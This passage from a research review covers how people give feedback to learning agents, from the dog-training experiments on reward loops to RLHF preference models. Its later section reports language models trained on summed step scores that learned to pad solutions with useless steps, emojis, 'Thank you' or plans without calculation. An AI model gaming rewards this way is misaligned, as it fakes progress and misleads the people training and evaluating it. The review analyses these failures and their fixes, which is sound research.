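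In these tests, a program gave the feedback instead of people. Someone had marked the best action in every state beforehand, and the program produced labels from this key, adding errors and omissions at a chosen rate. The results show what a learner can do if feedback consists of labels, but not whether people give feedback this way or find such a machine easier to teach. The evidence on ease of teaching comes from studies such as Loftin's. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later combined the idea with deep neural networks for much larger tasks and also tested it in simulation.

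### Picking up the dog

In *Teaching by Intervention*, Ho, Littman and Austerweil (2017) tested a way of teaching other than rewards, letting 35 online workers pick the dog up and put it down somewhere else. The yard was now seven tiles wide and four deep, with the dog's own bowl in one top corner and the neighbor's bowl in the other. The dog had to reach its own bowl without crossing either of two lawns. It behaved randomly on the first of 12 days and improved on a fixed schedule, as in Experiment 2.

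People intervened after 66% of wrong steps and 6% of correct ones. On average, 59% of a person's interventions returned the dog to where it was before the mistake, which Ho and colleagues call undoing. Another 15% moved it to the tile it should have gone to, which they call correcting. People seem to have rarely used a third method, backward chaining, in which the teacher starts the dog near its bowl and moves the starting point farther away as it learns.

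People undid the dog's mistakes much more often than they corrected them, which is a bit odd if they mainly wanted to inform it. A dog with four possible moves learns more from being moved to the right tile than from being put back, which only rules out one move. In simulations, undoing worked better than correcting for reward-maximizing learners, because a wrong step that is undone only delays the dog's food. This small result fits incentives at least as well as signals. But people undid mistakes less often than a reward maximizer needs, and Ho and colleagues suspect that a model of communication would better explain these occasional, local interventions. People may also have just wanted the dog to try again.

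### Punishments that cost nothing

Sarin and colleagues found that people expect harmless but communicative punishments to work as well as harmful ones. A punishment that doesn't hurt should have little effect on a learner who only wants to avoid unpleasant consequences, so this finding, unlike the loops, helps to tell signals from short-sighted incentives.

In another experiment from *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), people in some situations preferred the costless punishment. They also expected a punishment to teach more when its message was easier to work out. Sarin, Ho and colleagues conclude that people respond to punishment as a signal to interpret, not as a reward to maximize.

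This is probably the most direct support for the communication hypothesis outside the path-following task. It concerns what people expect from punishment, not how they train a learner step by step, so it doesn't settle what dog owners do. A punishment that causes no material loss can still be unpleasant, since most people dislike being told off.

### Replications and newer studies

The 2019 experiments seem to have no published direct replication. The earlier versions in Ho's thesis are not independent, and the corridor study by Chuang and colleagues used a different task. The basic result, that most people create positive reward cycles, would be easy to check with new participants and a few different maps.

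*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) studied the same difficulty by training TAMER in a small grid game with different proportions of positive feedback. When two-thirds of the feedback was positive, TAMER never achieved a return above −18. The researchers changed the algorithm so that it sometimes inserts negative feedback at random, which lets the robot break out of a loop.

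If a teacher praises wrong steps too, as the state trainers in Experiment 1a did, even a robot trained with TAMER, which is short-sighted, can end up going back and forth. The same study reports that people may give more positive feedback to a cuter robot, though only as a potential trend. If it holds, a robot's looks could make it harder to train.

*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) tries to change how people teach instead. People watch a robot move and rate its actions with a slider, and a second bar shows them the ideal reward so they can correct their own. They then practice on randomly chosen situations and actions to prepare for tasks they haven't seen. The ideal reward also penalizes large movements, which could damage the robot. Someone judging only whether the robot is going the right way might not think to penalize them.

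## How instructions and expertise change the feedback people give

Practice with an ideal reward is meant to change how people teach, but ordinary instructions may also change it unintentionally. If the instructions in the path-following experiments encouraged people to mark each step as right or wrong, the loops in their feedback are weaker evidence about what they expect from a dog.

### What Ho's participants knew about the dog

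In Experiment 1, Ho and colleagues asked people to train dogs to come indoors "by staying along the path and staying out of the garden". They told people that each dog should eventually be able to do this on its own, and that the feedback scale was balanced. In Experiments 2 and 3, people also read that their bonus depended on how well the learner did without them.

Ho and colleagues do not mention telling participants how the learner worked, in either their 2015 paper or their 2019 one. In Experiment 3, people knew that the learner would learn from their feedback, but not whether it would try to collect as much reward as possible or work out what they meant. Leaving this unexplained makes sense in experiments about what people assume, since an explanation would have replaced their assumptions.

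The goal may still have encouraged signaling, because it describes a route as well as a destination. A teacher who has to keep a dog on a particular path needs to check every step, while one who only has to get it indoors can wait to see whether it arrives. The interface also wouldn't continue until the teacher had responded to each step. The goal's wording may have encouraged state training too, since two of its three parts are about where the dog may walk. Someone who took "staying along the path" literally could reward a dog for walking the wrong way on it.

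Other parts of the instructions fit better with treating feedback as incentives. The balanced scale made it natural to think of shocks and treats as amounts that could cancel out. Sophie's teachers had read that their rewards were "messages", but Ho and colleagues don't report using that word with their participants.

The solo test could have influenced people toward either communication or incentives. A teacher who is communicating can expect a dog that has understood her to manage alone, while a teacher who is using incentives needs to build a habit that lasts without biscuits. Both would lose their bonus if the dog went in circles, so both had a reason to fix any loop they noticed. The test also gave people a reason to wean the dog off rewards, which may partly explain why rewards fell in Experiment 2.

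Ho and colleagues changed the labels on the scale and replaced the dog with a child, but they always asked for a particular route. We therefore can't tell how much that wording contributed to the loops.

### Telling teachers what silence means

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) varied what teachers knew about how the learner would interpret silence. They tested Griffith's algorithm, which treats feedback as "right" and "wrong" labels, with people instead of a simulated teacher. Their 26 volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man games that the researchers had played and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one.

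26 people first judged Pac-Man's moves under instructions that didn't mention silence. Then half of them read that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had not made a mistake, and the other half read that silence would mean it could have done better. Everyone judged the same moves again, in videos mirrored to make the games look new. On average, people were silent about 30% of the time.

Cederborg and colleagues then gave each set of judgments to a learning program and measured its average score over 1,000 games on each of two boards.

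| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher with one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People, no explanation of silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

Feedback became less useful when people believed silence would count as approval, and hardly changed when they believed the opposite. Tiredness doesn't explain the difference, since both groups were judging the moves for a second time.

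But the instructions also changed the standard for pressing a key. The "no mistake" group had to mark a move as bad whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and as correct only if they were sure it was the best move. A reasonable move that got a "correct" before might now get silence or even a "bad". The other group could still mark reasonable moves as correct. So the difference between the groups may come from the stricter standard and have little to do with silence. The difference is also less certain than the paper's narrow confidence intervals suggest, because they were calculated as if 30 runs with the same person's feedback were 30 independent results.

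The simulated teacher did worse than the volunteers even though its feedback was based on a strategy that always won. It marked any move that differed from that strategy as bad, even if the move could also win, whereas people could approve of several good strategies. The action-signaling learner in Fido's yard similarly assumes that the teacher has one correct action in mind for each tile. This assumption does little harm on a grid with one permitted path, but it could matter in a larger task.

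The study suggests that people adjust their feedback when they learn how a machine will interpret it. It can't show whether people would switch from signals to incentives, because the instructions defined the two keys as labels for actions. The games were also recordings, so participants never saw a learner exploit their praise.

Cederborg and colleagues also cite Thomaz and Breazeal's finding that people used the evaluation button less for encouragement when they had a separate button for motivating the learner. Some of the praise in Fido's yard may also have been encouragement. If so, a "keep going" button could have reduced the loops without changing anyone's view of how dogs learn.

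### Teaching people to add up rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people often compare two examples of behavior, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. This requires a *preference model*, an assumption about how people choose based on what they value. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could make people's choices fit such a model better.

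They mainly compared two models. Under the *partial return* model, people tend to prefer the clip in which the learner collects more reward. Under the *regret* model, they tend to prefer the clip in which it makes better decisions. The regret of a clip is

regret = sum over its steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)],

where Q\*(s, a) is the value a reward-maximizing learner would give to an action, and V\*(s) is the highest of those values in state *s*. Each term is the loss from not choosing the best action. It is MacGlashan's advantage function with the sign reversed and the best policy in place of the learner's current one.

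The participants judged a delivery vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose one clip shows the vehicle collecting coins while driving away from its destination, and another shows it driving straight there but stopping just short. The first clip has the higher total reward, but the second shows better decisions. Judging by total reward is like the reasoning of a dog that repeats a loop to collect more reward, while judging by decisions is closer to marking actions as correct.

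Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried showing people the relevant number for each clip, training them to calculate it, and changing only the question. The table shows whether each approach reliably moved people's choices toward the intended model, compared with a control group.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
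| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes | No |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly toward partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no reliable effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping they would consider the expected outcome. That question instead moved answers reliably toward regret, so the effect of a small change in wording can be hard to predict.

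The groups were small, and the statistical tests treated every comparison as independent even though each person made dozens. The trained groups also saw different questions, so training may not be the only cause of the change in their choices.

People who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to stay focused when they moved to the new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices in the new game already fit the regret model better than the choices of people trained in partial return fit the partial return model. The untrained people's choices agree with Ho's view that people tend to judge whether an action is right, but don't show what people would expect a learner to do with that judgment.

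For dog training, the most useful result is that people could learn to add up rewards and then do it in a new game. A teacher with this skill could check whether her feedback lets the dog gain net reward by repeating a loop of actions. But she would have to think of the loop herself and add up rewards she is still deciding on, whereas the participants in this study judged finished clips using point values they had already learned.

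### Experts who know that the learner maximizes reward

Ho and colleagues mention that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create reward cycles. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied experts' mistakes more systematically in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train the best agent they could by choosing an algorithm, its settings and a reward function.

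The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It had to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. On each step, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function assigned one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

Booth and colleagues found that 53% of the experts they studied wrote reward functions that failed to encode the task, meaning that the behavior that earned the most reward differed substantially from what the experts intended. The experts typically used reward to judge how good each situation or action was, whereas the algorithms maximize total reward over time.

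A sensible ranking of the four situations can still produce the wrong behavior. Suppose an expert gives −1 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, +0.9 when it is only hungry, and +1 whenever it is fed. If the food is three steps from the water, an agent that eats until it gets thirsty and then goes for a drink averages about 0.6 per step. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking averages about 0.7, because it never walks while thirsty. This resembles Fido's loop, in which partial success brings more reward than doing the task.

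Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had *overfit* their reward function, so it suited their chosen algorithm or settings but worked less well with others. In simulations, the researchers tested 5,196 reward functions with different discount rates, learning rates and algorithms. The functions that worked best with one setup were often not the best with another.

These results weaken an important step in Ho's argument. Ho and colleagues reason that people who thought of feedback as incentives would avoid or remove loops. Booth's experts were setting incentives, since they had chosen the reward-maximizing algorithm themselves. Most of them still got the incentives wrong. So a teacher whose praise creates a loop may expect her dog to interpret it as a signal, or she may be trying to set incentives and doing it badly.

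But writing a reward function differs from responding to a dog. The experts had to choose four numbers that would work for the agent's whole lifetime, and they wanted it to learn quickly, which can make intermediate rewards attractive. The dog's owner can respond to each step separately and change her mind the next day. Experts also revise their rewards after seeing what goes wrong, whereas Ho's teachers had one learner and ten short days. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

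Knowing how the learner works may still help. Nearly half of the experts encoded their task correctly, while only one of the 39 people in Experiment 1 gave feedback that looked suited to a reward maximizer. But the tasks were too different for a fair comparison, and we can't tell what expertise adds until beginners attempt Booth's task.

### Testing informed teachers

Ho's participants taught live but didn't know what the learner was trying to do. Booth's experts knew, but they wrote their rewards in advance. Ho and colleagues suggest testing whether some contexts can prompt people to treat a learner purely as a reward maximizer, and an experiment could do this by giving live teachers different amounts of information:

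- One group would receive the original instructions.
- Another would also read that the dog plans ahead and tries to earn as much praise and as many biscuits as it can.
- A third would read this and watch a dog in a different yard walk in circles for praise.
- A fourth would also practice adding up the feedback around a loop.

Before meeting the dog, every participant would rate all 24 steps, as in Experiment 1. These ratings would show how people use the information before they learn from the dog's behavior. Participants would then train the neutral model-based dog from Experiment 3b, which is easier to interpret because it takes no random steps.

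If the description alone removed most of the loops, people would evidently be able to set incentives for a patient reward maximizer, and the loops in the original experiments would be good evidence that they normally expect a different kind of learner. If the loops disappeared only after the demonstration or the practice, the main difficulty would be noticing the problem, and the original loops would be much weaker evidence of what people expect. The group that reads only the description matters most, because removing loops after an explicit warning would show only that people can act on the warning.

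A warning might only make people more cautious, so that they shrink all their feedback equally. This would be easy to detect, because halving every reward and punishment leaves a loop just as attractive compared with going into the house. A teacher who understands the problem has to reduce her praise for intermediate steps relative to her other feedback. The researchers could also give half of each group a goal that mentions only the house and the garden, to test whether asking for a particular path encourages people to reward every step along it.

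This test would also help in interpreting the earlier proposal to compare dogs with different amounts of foresight. That comparison works only if teachers can choose suitable incentives based on a description of a dog, and Booth's results suggest that many can't.

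## Step-by-step correctness labels used as rewards for language models

Booth's experts knew they were writing rewards for a machine to maximize. Some people who help train language models only mark whether each step of a solution is correct, and engineers later decide whether to use those marks as rewards.

A language model usually solves a math problem by writing out steps. Engineers can reward it for reaching the right answer, but when it fails, that reward doesn't show which step was wrong. They can also train a second model, called a *process reward model* (PRM), to predict whether each step is correct. The PRM learns from labeled examples, and its score for a step is typically the probability that the step is correct.

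Training a language model to maximize the sum of these scores is much like giving a biscuit for every correct step to a dog that wants biscuits. Any extra step with a positive score raises the total, so the model can get a higher total by writing more steps than by solving the problem. Even a step that repeats an earlier one is rewarded, though it brings the solution no closer. This resembles a positive reward cycle, except that the model never returns to exactly the same state, because its text keeps getting longer.

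### Labels for choosing among solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used human labels to choose among a language model's solutions. They trained a process reward model (PRM) on about 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions. A language model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the researchers picked the solution to each problem with the best PRM score. The chosen solution was right for 78.2% of the problems. They did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

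A solution's score was the product of its step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct. No step score is above 1, so adding steps couldn't raise the solution's score. Using the lowest step score instead worked almost as well (77.6%).

The labels also contained information that could have discouraged padding. A "neutral" step was correct, reasonable and easy to check, while a "positive" step also had to make progress toward the solution. Early in the project, some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made very little progress. The distinction between neutral and positive steps resembles the one between walking on the path and walking toward the house in Experiment 1a, which the state trainers ignored. But Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions. This was reasonable for choosing among finished solutions, where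 the alternative gave 77.4%, but counting them this way would matter a lot to a learner that earns a reward for every step.

### What happens when the scores are added up

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried using step scores as rewards. They trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter language model on math problems. It always received a reward for a correct final answer, and in some versions also one from a learned reward model. The table shows its accuracy on a standard set of test problems.

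| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and a learned score for the whole solution | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answer, with both clipping and differences | 31.4% |

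Adding up the step scores left the model much worse at math than before training, even though it was still rewarded for correct answers. The 11.2% figure is from the first pass through the training problems, and performance fell sharply after that.

The model had learned to write many short, useless steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with steps like "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and eventually wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. Its total reward was about 146. In Gao and colleagues' setup, a correct answer earned 5, so six extra steps at 0.9 each earned more than solving the problem.

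Some of the useless steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, meaning the PRM rated them as probably wrong. They still added to the total because a probability can't be negative, whereas Fido's owner could give negative feedback by scolding him.

Gao and colleagues' labeling method probably made the problem worse. They had another language model continue from each step eight times, and labeled the step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. This tests whether that model can still reach the answer from the step. By the same standard, Fido would be rewarded on every tile in the yard, because he can get to the house from all of them. A line like "Step done" after a good solution doesn't stop the model from reaching the answer, so it would usually count as correct.

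### Ways to stop padding from paying

Gao and colleagues tested two changes to the step rewards. The first, which they call Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

If η is 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.3 gets −0.5. Together with the reward for a correct answer, these step rewards resemble the feedback from the incentive-minded teacher in Ho's simulations.

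Their other change, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets nothing, and the step before it keeps its full score. If we add up the rewards from any step before the last through the end, the later scores cancel and leave only that step's own score, however long the solution is. Delta therefore makes the model myopic about step scores, while the reward for the final answer still counts toward every step.

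The cancellation resembles potential-based shaping, but Delta doesn't have the same guarantee, because its total depends on how well the model's first step scores.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proposed using the lowest step score as the value of the whole solution. The table compares these rules using illustrative scores for three responses to a problem that needs three steps. The first response contains only those steps, each with a score of 0.9. The second adds five harmless repetitions, also scored 0.9. The third is only "Thank you", which the PRM mistakenly scores 0.95. The table leaves out any reward for a correct answer.

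| Rule | Three needed steps | With five repetitions | Only "Thank you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.95 |
| Differences (Delta) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The repetitions almost triple the solution's reward under the sum but make no difference under Delta or the minimum. However, the minimum can favor solutions with only a few safe steps, because each additional step risks lowering the score.

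The product has this problem too, and so does a reward in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the logarithm of each step's probability of being correct. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the three needed steps earn −0.32 and the padded solution earns −0.84. Padding now lowers the total reward, but so does every useful step that the PRM isn't certain about.

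*SHAPE* (2026) instead rewards increases in an estimate of how promising the solution is, and subtracts a small penalty that grows with the length of each segment of text. Repetition that leaves the estimate unchanged therefore gets a slightly negative reward, while a useful step can still get a positive one. This deliberately gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping to favor shorter solutions.

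### How well the minimum works

Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model (PRM) on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, so their results show that the problem isn't limited to automatic labels. When they added up the PRM's scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the language model's average on five math benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Also rewarding correct answers on some of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

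The model had learned to write plans without solving the problems. In one example, it described seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression, including which identities to use, but never did the calculation. General plans tend to score well, presumably because they contain little that could be wrong.

With the minimum, the model reached 49.3% using only step scores, slightly more than the 48.3% it reached with only rewards for correct answers. Methods that used step scores needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. But at about update 270, the model's accuracy dropped sharply while its PRM reward rose. It had started responding with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score can't reflect that no solution follows. The 49.3% comes from the best version saved during training, which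 makes the method look more reliable than it would be for someone who couldn't check the answers.

Cheng and colleagues had better results when they also rewarded correct answers on 800 of the 8,000 training problems. Training was stable, and the average rose to 53.3%. But a run on another model, with the step rewards doubled, still collapsed at update 365. The model had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer.

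A language model can also affect how its solution is divided into steps. Cheng and colleagues treated each blank line as the end of a step. One way of calculating the training signal penalized solutions with more steps, and the model trained with it stopped writing blank lines and put everything into a single step. Fido can't change what counts as a step, because the researchers drew the tiles.

### What later studies add

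Other researchers have seen the same pattern in different tasks. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that models rapidly increased their step rewards by repeating themselves while their accuracy fell. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques, which raised this reward but lowered its reward for the final outcome.

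*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a case more like Fido circling in the yard. A video-editing program earned rewards for good intermediate behavior, such as inspecting the images and reflecting on its work. Eventually, it kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. The researchers fixed this by reducing the weight of the intermediate rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30, much as the teachers in Experiment 2 gave less for correct steps as the dog improved. The program then scored 0.568 on three kinds of task, compared with 0.559 when it was trained with rewards only for the outcome, so the step rewards had little lasting effect on success.

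Gao and colleagues also found small gains. Their best method beat training on correct answers alone by less than one percentage point on the small model, and by about 0.2 points on the strongest model they tested. Preventing exploitation is necessary for step scores to be useful as rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that they'll add much.

Better labels may not solve the problem. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) compared a process reward model (PRM) trained on correctness labels with one trained without them, using another language model's probabilities. Language models quickly learned to exploit the PRM trained on labels. They also exploited the other one, but less often and less severely.

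Engineers can also avoid adding up step scores. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to judge each step, explain its judgments and then give a verdict on the whole solution. They got their best result by rewarding only the final verdict. A language model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six math benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when rewarded for matching the known answers. The step judgments still influenced the verdict, but extra correct steps added no reward by themselves.

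### Where the parallel with dog training ends

These studies test what algorithms do with correctness labels, so we can learn little from them about what people intend when they give feedback. Lightman's labelers followed detailed instructions for marking the correctness of finished solutions. They weren't training a learner they could watch, and engineers decided later to add up the scores. The loops in Fido's yard are interesting partly because nobody told the teachers to treat their rewards as correctness labels.

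Often there is no human teacher. Rahman and colleagues had a language model check each step 16 times and used the majority verdict as the step's label. The researchers labeled 788 steps themselves, and the model's labels matched theirs on 89% of them. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) gets step scores from a general-purpose model without training it for the task.

Some of the failures also come from errors in the PRM, which would be a problem however engineers combined its scores. A person who asked for the length of a line in a triangle wouldn't reward the answer "Happy Birthday". A human teacher could also notice the padding and stop rewarding it, whereas a fixed PRM keeps giving the same scores. The parallel with human teaching is closest for harmless repetitions, where each score may be defensible and the problem comes from adding the scores up.

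### Why comparisons of whole answers can't reveal a cycle

People also help train language models by choosing the better of two complete answers. If an answer counts as one action, this is like the choice between two levers. No later action can earn more reward, so the comparison can't show which kind of learner the person had in mind.

A reward for the whole answer can't contain a positive reward cycle, because the model receives one score and can't collect it again by repeating a step. In Gao's experiment, adding a learned score for the whole solution left the number of steps about the same as training on correct answers alone. Whole-answer rewards can still teach bad habits, such as writing long answers if people tend to prefer them. But this would reflect a preference that people expressed about whole answers, whereas a summed step reward can favor a padded solution that nobody would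 choose over the short one.

Cycles become possible again if people rate several successive actions and engineers add up the ratings. For example, a chat program that earned a reward for every helpful reply could earn more by stretching one good answer over five replies.
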